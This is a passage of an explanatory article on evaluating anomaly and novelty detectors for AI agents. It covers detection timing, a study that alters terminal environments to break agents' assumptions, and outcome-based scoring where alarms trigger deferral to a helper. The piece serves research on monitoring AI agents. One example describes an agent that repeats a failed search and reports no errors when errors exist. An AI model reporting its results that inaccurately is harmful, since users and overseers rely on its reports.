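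MOOD scores finished conversations, so it doesn't measure how long a detector takes to raise an alarm. A monitor that has to stop an agent from sending an email must check the conversation before it ends. A monitor that ran after each of 50 messages, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate per check, would flag about 40 percent of safe conversations if the checks were independent. The real figure would be lower, because each check covers mostly the same text as the one before.

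### Are the novelties realistic?

Some novelties, such as multiplying gravity by ten, are easy to program but unlikely to occur. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tried to create novelties that could occur in practice, for agents that work by typing commands into a computer terminal. Their system starts from a successful attempt at a task, identifies an assumption behind it, and changes the computer so that the assumption fails. It keeps the change only if the original solution stops working and an adapted one succeeds.

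In one task, the agent has to count the errors and warnings in log files. The altered version stores the same text in a different encoding, so an ordinary search returns zero matches without an error message. One agent became suspicious, inspected the files and counted correctly. Another repeated the search and reported that there were no errors.

Singh and colleagues rated each novelty from 1 to 5 for plausibility (whether it could occur in practice) and fidelity (how closely the altered computer reproduces the real condition). Of 345 novelties, 72 percent scored 4 or 5 for plausibility, and 87 percent did so for fidelity. Only 27, or 8 percent, scored 5 for plausibility, the rating for documented or widely recognised failures.

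Few OOD benchmarks rate realism, so these ratings are progress. But GPT-5.5 both designed the novelties and rated them, and a model will probably rate its own proposals as plausible. Ratings from system administrators, or a comparison with real incident reports, would be better evidence. GPT-5.5's ratings also don't measure how often each change occurs, which a user would need to know to calculate precision.

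The study measured how well agents adapt on their own, without a detector. On the first of three task collections, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84.1 to 53.4 percent. When the researchers told the agents exactly what had changed, the agents recovered 71.7 percent of the loss on average. An ordinary detector alarm would probably help less, because it would only indicate that something was unusual.

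Noticing the change was often easier than adapting to it. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised that something was wrong in about 80 percent of attempts, but GPT-5.5 then found a method that worked in 77.5 percent of attempts and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1 percent. For an agent like Grok-4.20, an alarm would be most useful if it brought in someone who could solve the problem. The benchmark can't test that. It also leaves out any novelty the solver model couldn't overcome, where asking for help would matter most.

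### Scoring by outcome

In a more direct test, each alarm triggers deferral, and the researchers record the agent's return or the harm done. Requests for help need a price or a limit, because otherwise the best policy would be to ask at every step. If $R$ is the return of the agent and helper together, $N$ the number of requests and $c$ the cost of each, the score is

$$E[R] - c\,E[N]$$

With a limit of $K$ requests for help per episode, the score is the average return, and the detector should use its requests at the steps where help would raise the return most. These aren't necessarily the most novel steps, because an agent may cope well with a strange input or be about to do something irreversible after a fairly ordinary one.

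A small example shows how far this can depart from AUROC. The hospital's agent takes ten steps on a case. The child's scan arrives at step 6, and the agent files the report at step 8. Two detectors, C and D, give these scores:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Detector D | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

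Scores in ordinary cases sometimes reach 8, so the hospital has set the threshold at 8.5. Detector C has a perfect AUROC on this case but raises its alarm at step 9, after the agent has filed the report. Detector D has an AUROC of 52 percent and raises its alarm at step 6. If a wrong report is as bad as 100 unnecessary reviews and a request is as bad as one, the total harm, measured in unnecessary reviews, is 101 with C, 1 with D and 100 with no detector.

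Early false alarms are especially harmful when an agent can make only a limited number of requests. Suppose an agent has one request per episode, and its detector has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm at each step, independent of the other steps. The chance that the agent still has its request when a fault begins at step 166 is about 0.02 percent.

The reinforcement-learning benchmarks above use outcomes to design tests, not to score detectors. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro kept only the altered versions in which the agent failed. Nasvytis and colleagues chose noise levels that reduced the reward by about 1, 25 and 50 percent, but the noise was also present before the anomaly, so those figures don't measure the anomaly's harm.

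The delays in *OOD-RL-Bench* give a rough indication of whether a better AUROC would improve deferral. If a safer controller took over at the first alarm, it would have an average of 285 of the 334 steps with the time-series detector and 62 with PEDM. Across all eight detectors, there is practically no rank correlation between same-time AUROC and speed (−0.05). Without PEDM and its very strict threshold, the correlation is 0.43, so a better ranking may help somewhat when thresholds are more alike. Speed alone doesn't determine the outcome, because an early alarm may be false, and the number of steps the safer controller needs depends on when the craft becomes impossible to save. Researchers could measure the outcome by letting a second controller finish the landing after each alarm, with the same limit on requests for every detector, and comparing the returns.
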